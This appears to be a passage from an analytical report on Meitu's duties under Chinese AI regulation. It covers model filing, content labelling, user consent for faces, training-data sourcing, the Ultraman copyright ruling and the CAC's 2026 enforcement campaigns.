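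The two companies also agreed to work together on online shopping tools and AI. 林 and 夏 expected the deal to bring Meitu's picture and video tools to small and medium-sized merchants on Taobao, Tmall and Lazada, Alibaba's shopping platform in Southeast Asia. The investment needs no AI filing, but the tools may need one. If Alibaba's merchant software had a button that called MiracleVision, it would be directly using a filed model, and Alibaba would normally need an application registration for the software.

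On 11 September 2025, Meitu (2025) announced that it would in turn use Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's family of image and video models, to power video features such as "AI Animation" and "Creative Effects" in the Meitu app, Wink, Kaipai and RoboNeo. It would also use Tongyi Wanxiang to improve the training of its own specialised models.

The first purpose is easy to classify if Meitu leaves Wanxiang unchanged. Qian counts a model as deployed, not developed, when a company calls it through an API or runs an unmodified copy on its own machines. Those features would then need application registration, provided Alibaba had filed Wanxiang.

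For the second purpose, Meitu might use Wanxiang's pictures to train MiracleVision. MiracleVision would then remain Meitu's model, and the question would again be whether its filing needs an update. Or Meitu might further train an openly available Wanxiang model on portraits. Qian counts such fine-tuning as development, so the result would need a model filing. The announcement doesn't specify which method Meitu uses.

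### How much Meitu relies on outside models

Meitu reports that MiracleVision handled 96.3% of generative calls in early 2026. By that count, the company mostly uses its own model rather than renting other companies' models, although Wu describes it as an application company.

The remaining 3.7% may understate the role of outside models. A call that produces a short film counts the same as one that smooths a background, although the film needs far more computation, and Meitu announced it would use Wanxiang for video. The figure also depends on what Meitu calls MiracleVision. If the family includes a fine-tuned version of someone else's model, calls to that version count as Meitu's own. Other outside models do work that MiracleVision wasn't built for. The broker report *美图公司* (2025) says Meitu works with outside language models on features such as AI-PPT, which makes presentation slides.

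The share makes no difference to the filing rules. A feature that sends one request in a thousand to an outside model needs the same registration as one that sends them all, as long as it meets the public opinion test. These are the most likely routes for Meitu's main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Meitu offers MiracleVision in its mainland apps | Model filing and algorithm filing |
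| A Meitu app uses an unmodified outside model that its developer has filed | Application registration |
| Meitu fine-tunes an outside model and offers the result to the public | New model filing |
| Meitu trains MiracleVision on an outside model's output | Existing filing, possibly with a reported change |
| Another company's public app calls MiracleVision | Application registration by that company |
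| Meitu trains a custom model for a client's public app | Probably a new model filing |
| A Meitu app uses an outside model only for users abroad | None under the Interim Measures |

Meitu may train custom models for clients, since its March 2024 release lists "model training" among the services it sells to business customers. It is unclear under the rules whether Meitu or the client should file such a model. The last row matters because more than a third of Meitu's users are outside mainland China. Meitu can offer them a foreign model that nobody has filed with the CAC, but it would have to keep that model out of the mainland version of the same app.

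Users of mainland apps should be able to see which model they are using. A Beijing notice reported by 智通財經 (2025) requires individual functions, as well as whole apps, to display the filed model's name and number. If officials in Fujian interpret the rule the same way, Wink should name MiracleVision beside the features it powers and Wanxiang beside the others.

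## What must Meitu do about labels, personal data and training data?

After filing its model, Meitu still has to label what the model makes, get consent for some of the personal data it handles, and keep records of where its training images came from. The labelling duty is the newest and most precise of the three.

### The labelling rules

The labelling measures, which the CAC and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in the AI law database AGORA, distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with a picture). According to Asia Growth Partners' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Measures*, explicit labels are for people viewing the content, and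 implicit labels are for the platforms and regulators that handle the file.

The details are in the standard, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates in full. A picture's explicit label must be text at an edge or corner that includes "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for generation or synthesis. The text's height must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. A video needs the same text on its opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio can have a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The standard permits an invisible watermark in the picture itself but doesn't require one. This is a weakness, because a screenshot doesn't keep the original picture's metadata.

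Platforms where people post pictures must also read the metadata and tell viewers when AI made the content. Before listing an app, a store must check whether it generates content and, separately, whether it labels that content properly, according to Han Kun's overview. Huawei has added a review of filings and labels to its app store, according to the CAC's July 2026 notice on its campaign against AI misuse. A store could therefore object to missing labels in a Meitu app before any official looked at it. Users must declare AI content when they post it, a duty that was already in the draft described in Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*.

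### Labelling one product picture

Suppose the lamp seller uses Designkit to put her lamp in an AI-generated living room, and saves a picture 1,200 pixels wide and 1,600 high. The picture needs both kinds of label because the room is AI-generated, even though the lamp is real.

For the explicit label, Meitu could put "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in the lower right corner. The picture's shortest side is 1,200 pixels, so the text must be at least 60 pixels high. At that size, the four characters would span about a sixth of the picture's width.

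For the implicit label, Meitu adds a field called "AIGC" to the metadata, with these parts:

| Part | What it records | In the lamp picture |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if someone suspects it | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company that generated it | The Meitu company that runs Designkit |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the content | A number from Meitu |
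| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the generator | Perhaps a digital signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the company distributing it | Meitu at first, then the shopping platform |
| PropagateID | The distributor's unique number for the content | Same as ProduceID at first, then the platform's number |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the distributor | Up to the platform |

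When she uploads the picture to Taobao, the platform should find the 1 in the metadata and tell shoppers that the picture is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but she declares that she used AI, the platform should treat the picture as possibly AI-generated. If she declares nothing and the platform's own software finds signs of AI, it should mark the picture as suspected of being AI-generated.

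If a seller doesn't want a visible label on a product photo, Article 9 of the labelling measures lets Meitu give her a copy without the explicit label at her request. Meitu must first make clear in its user agreement that she is responsible for labelling the picture and for how it is used. It must also keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file, so Taobao can still recognise the picture as AI-generated.

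Article 10 bans people from maliciously removing labels and from providing tools for doing so. This is a problem for a photo-editing company, because a brush that removes a passer-by from a picture can also remove a text label from the corner. The word "maliciously" probably protects a general-purpose brush, but a function advertised for removing AI labels would be much harder to defend.

Article 8 requires Meitu to explain its labelling in its user agreement, but an outsider can learn more by testing the apps. A tester could save a generated picture, look for the text label and search the metadata for "AIGC". This requires the original file, because messaging apps often strip metadata. A missing AIGC field would be better evidence of a breach than a missing text label, since Article 9 allows some copies without the text. No regulator or researcher appears to have published such a test of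 Meitu's apps.

### When does retouching need a label?

Most people use Meitu's apps to improve their own photos, and the labelling rules are less clear about these edits than about generated images of living rooms. Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions requires explicit labels for a list of services that could mislead the public, including generating faces, swapping faces and other editing that significantly changes a person's identity features. An annex to the labelling standard adds text-to-image and image-to-video services, but the annex is not binding.

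Many of Meitu's functions, such as slimming a jaw or enlarging the eyes, fall between clearing up a spot, which doesn't change who a person appears to be, and swapping the face, which does. The rules don't define "significantly". A sensible test would be whether someone who knows the person would still recognise them. But extending a photo beyond its frame would need a label even if the face stayed the same, because the AI generates the new part of the scene.

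A practical argument for reading the rule narrowly is that Meitu's AI features enhance most of the pictures its users process. If every enhanced picture needed an explicit label, most selfies from its apps would have visible text in the corner.

Implicit labels may be required more often. Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions requires a technical mark on deep synthesis content generally, including enhanced images, so a cautious company might add the AIGC field to every photo its AI has altered. But the standard has no value for "edited with AI". If Meitu entered 1 for a lightly retouched selfie, a platform would tell viewers that the picture was AI-generated. Entering 2 would also be odd, because Meitu knows what its software did.

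Meitu Xiuxiu's new Smart mode recognises the face, features and body in a portrait and recommends suitable retouching tools, according to Sina's *美图秀秀上线Smart模式，AI自动推荐修图工具* (2026). Recommending a tool doesn't generate content, so whether a label is needed depends on which tool the user then applies.

The consent rule for face editing doesn't depend on how large the change is. Read literally, it means that a user who smooths the skin of everyone in a group photo should ask them all first. Few users probably do, but the provider only has to remind users to ask. Han Kun's lawyers recommend a separate consent pop-up in the editing process.

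### The 2017 privacy dispute

In January 2017, Meitu's app became popular abroad for turning selfies into anime-style portraits. Security researchers examined its code and found that the Android version collected the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the handset. The Intercept's *Popular Selfie App Sending User Data to China, Researchers Say* (2017) reported that the app also collected the MAC address (another hardware identifier), the time zone, the screen resolution and details of the SIM card. The researchers cautioned against calling this a backdoor, since the app asked permission for at least some of the data. One of them, Bennett, called its permissions "seriously long" and thought people might grant them without understanding them.

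The iPhone version could collect less, mainly because Apple blocks apps from reading such identifiers. Zdziarski (2017), in *Technical Analysis*, found an unusual number of advertising trackers in it but no sign that it was stealing personal data, with location as a possible exception. He called the app junkware and "not malicious". He also left two points open:

- The app contained code that could read the location stored in a user's photos and pass it to trackers. He couldn't tell whether this code was active.
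- The app used a tool called JSPatch to download and run code from a server. Meitu could therefore change some of the app's behaviour without another review by Apple.

Meitu told CNET that it needed its own tracking because China blocks the tracking services of Google's and Apple's app stores. Android Authority's *Meitu* (2017) reports that the company used both in-house and third-party tracking systems. According to Global Voices' *Popular Chinese Selfie App Meitu Prompts Privacy Fears* (2017), a spokesperson said the app used location to choose advertisements and collected IP addresses in case competitors hacked it. Meitu denied selling user data or sharing it with the Chinese government, and said the data went "ONLY to Meitu".

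That last statement is hard to reconcile with the third-party systems Meitu had described to CNET. Zdziarski also found that the trackers sent details about the phone to tracker servers. The statement could be true if the outside companies supplied only software and Meitu ran all the servers, but none of these accounts establishes that.

Hong Kong Free Press' *Popular Chinese selfie app Meitu prompts privacy fears* (2017) quotes the developer Matthew Garrett, who pointed out that well-known apps from other companies did "exactly the same thing", though he still considered the practice a concern. The spokesperson didn't answer questions about what consumer data Chinese law requires Meitu to give the government, so Meitu's denial covers only what it said it was doing at the time, not what officials could demand. The dispute did lead to more disclosure. The Intercept found that Meitu's website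 now had a privacy policy that mentioned the IMEI.

Criticism continued after 2017. In November 2018, the China Consumers Association reviewed 100 popular apps and said that 91, including Meitu Xiuxiu, appeared to collect too much personal information. In June 2020, India banned Meitu and 58 other Chinese apps, citing national security. The ban is weak evidence about Meitu's conduct because the government gave the same reasons for all 59 apps and published no findings about Meitu specifically.

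### Faces and uploads today

The 2017 dispute was mostly about numbers that identify phones. Generative AI makes the photos themselves a bigger concern because large image models usually run on a company's servers, so users have to upload their pictures. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes biometric data as sensitive and requires separate consent to use it. Article 11 of the Interim Measures also bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify a user.

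Providers may train on what users enter, but the 2024 security standard requires them to tell users and give them a way to refuse. If users refuse through a setting, they must be able to reach it within four clicks of the main screen. Agreeing to a long privacy policy at installation would probably not count as separate consent to train on someone's face.

These conditions matter to Wu's argument that user feedback justifies Meitu having its own model. If "feedback" means the uploaded photos, Meitu needs consent to train on the faces in them. It might also mean records of which results people saved or discarded. Meitu could learn a lot about its users' taste from those records, with much less risk to their privacy.

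### Where the training pictures came from

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, to respect intellectual property and to get consent for personal information unless another law provides an exception. Han Kun's lawyers say that a company should keep a register showing where its data came from, whether the source was lawful and who owns the rights. Besides the sampling tests, the 2024 security standard specifies what a company needs for each type of source:

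| Source of pictures | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Open datasets | An open licence or other authorisation |
| Pictures it collects itself, for example from websites | Collection records, and nothing from sources that clearly forbid collection |
| Pictures it buys | A valid contract, and the seller's assurances and proof about source, quality and safety |
| Users' uploads | Records of the users' authorisation |

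An outsider can't tell which of these sources Meitu used for MiracleVision, but when the company announced in February 2024 that it was buying Zcool (站酷), it said it planned to use Zcool's licensed material for its AI models. Zcool is a website where Chinese designers show their work, and it also licenses stock pictures. Meitu may have wanted the pictures more than the revenue. *美图18周年，吴欣鸿披露AI创新产品进展* (杨, 2026) reports a speech in which Wu put Zcool in the company's second tier, for products that earn from millions to tens of millions a year.

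Meitu says it completed MiracleVision's registration a month before the announcement. Unless Meitu already had a licence from Zcool, the version that officials tested was probably trained on little or none of this material. V5 is more likely to have been trained on it, because Meitu did much of V5's foundational training in 2024.

Buying Zcool also didn't automatically give Meitu the right to train on everything there. Designers normally keep the copyright in work they post, and an ordinary stock licence may let a customer print a picture in an advertisement without permitting training. Portraits also need consent from the people in them, and someone who agreed to appear in advertising may not have agreed to AI training. With contracts that cover these uses, Zcool would still be a much safer source than pictures collected from the web.

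### The Ultraman ruling

The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued the operator of a website whose image generator drew the character when users asked for him. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the operator had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. It ordered the operator to take measures such as keyword filtering, so that normal prompts would no longer produce similar pictures.

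The court also found that the operator hadn't taken reasonable care, because it had no proper way for rights holders to complain, didn't warn users against infringing other people's rights and didn't label its pictures prominently. A missing label can therefore count against a company in a copyright case as well as with the CAC.

The plaintiff asked for RMB300,000 and received RMB10,000, which would be a trivial amount for Meitu. It also asked that the operator delete the Ultraman material from the training data, which could have cost far more. The court refused that request because the operator hadn't trained the model, which was another company's. Meitu might be able to use this defence for features that run on Alibaba's unmodified Wanxiang, but not for MiracleVision, which it trained itself. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow this ruling, so they might decide differently about either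 kind of feature.

### Enforcement in 2026

Early enforcement of the labelling rules fell heavily on people who posted unlabelled content. In February 2026, authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

*China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported that in April the CAC had the operators of three ByteDance products summoned for failing to label AI content effectively. The products were CapCut, a video editor similar to Meitu's Wink; Dreamina, an image and video generator similar to WHEE; and Catbox, which lets people create virtual characters. The labelling measures leave penalties to other laws, and *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (TechNode, 2026) reported that the CAC also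 cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures. The case is a warning for Meitu because officials evidently apply the labelling rules to editing apps with AI functions too.

The CAC also launched a wider campaign against AI misuse that month. It planned to check large models' registration, content review and training data security, according to the government website gov.cn. The first phase dealt with unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels. The second focused on harmful content, including false information, impersonation and material that harms children.

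| | First phase, reported July 2026 | Second phase, reported September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

In the first phase, officials also had nine open datasets taken down for breaking the rules. A company that trained a model on one of them could have a problem even if the model had passed every test.

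Neither of the CAC's notices names Meitu. The September notice partly masks the names of four offending products, including "N**t" and "甜*圈", but none of the four fits a main Meitu app. Both notices describe the work of regulators in places such as Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong, and neither mentions Fujian, Meitu's home province. Officials dealt with more than 16,000 products in the two phases and identified only a few in the notices, so Meitu's absence is weak evidence that its apps passed an inspection.
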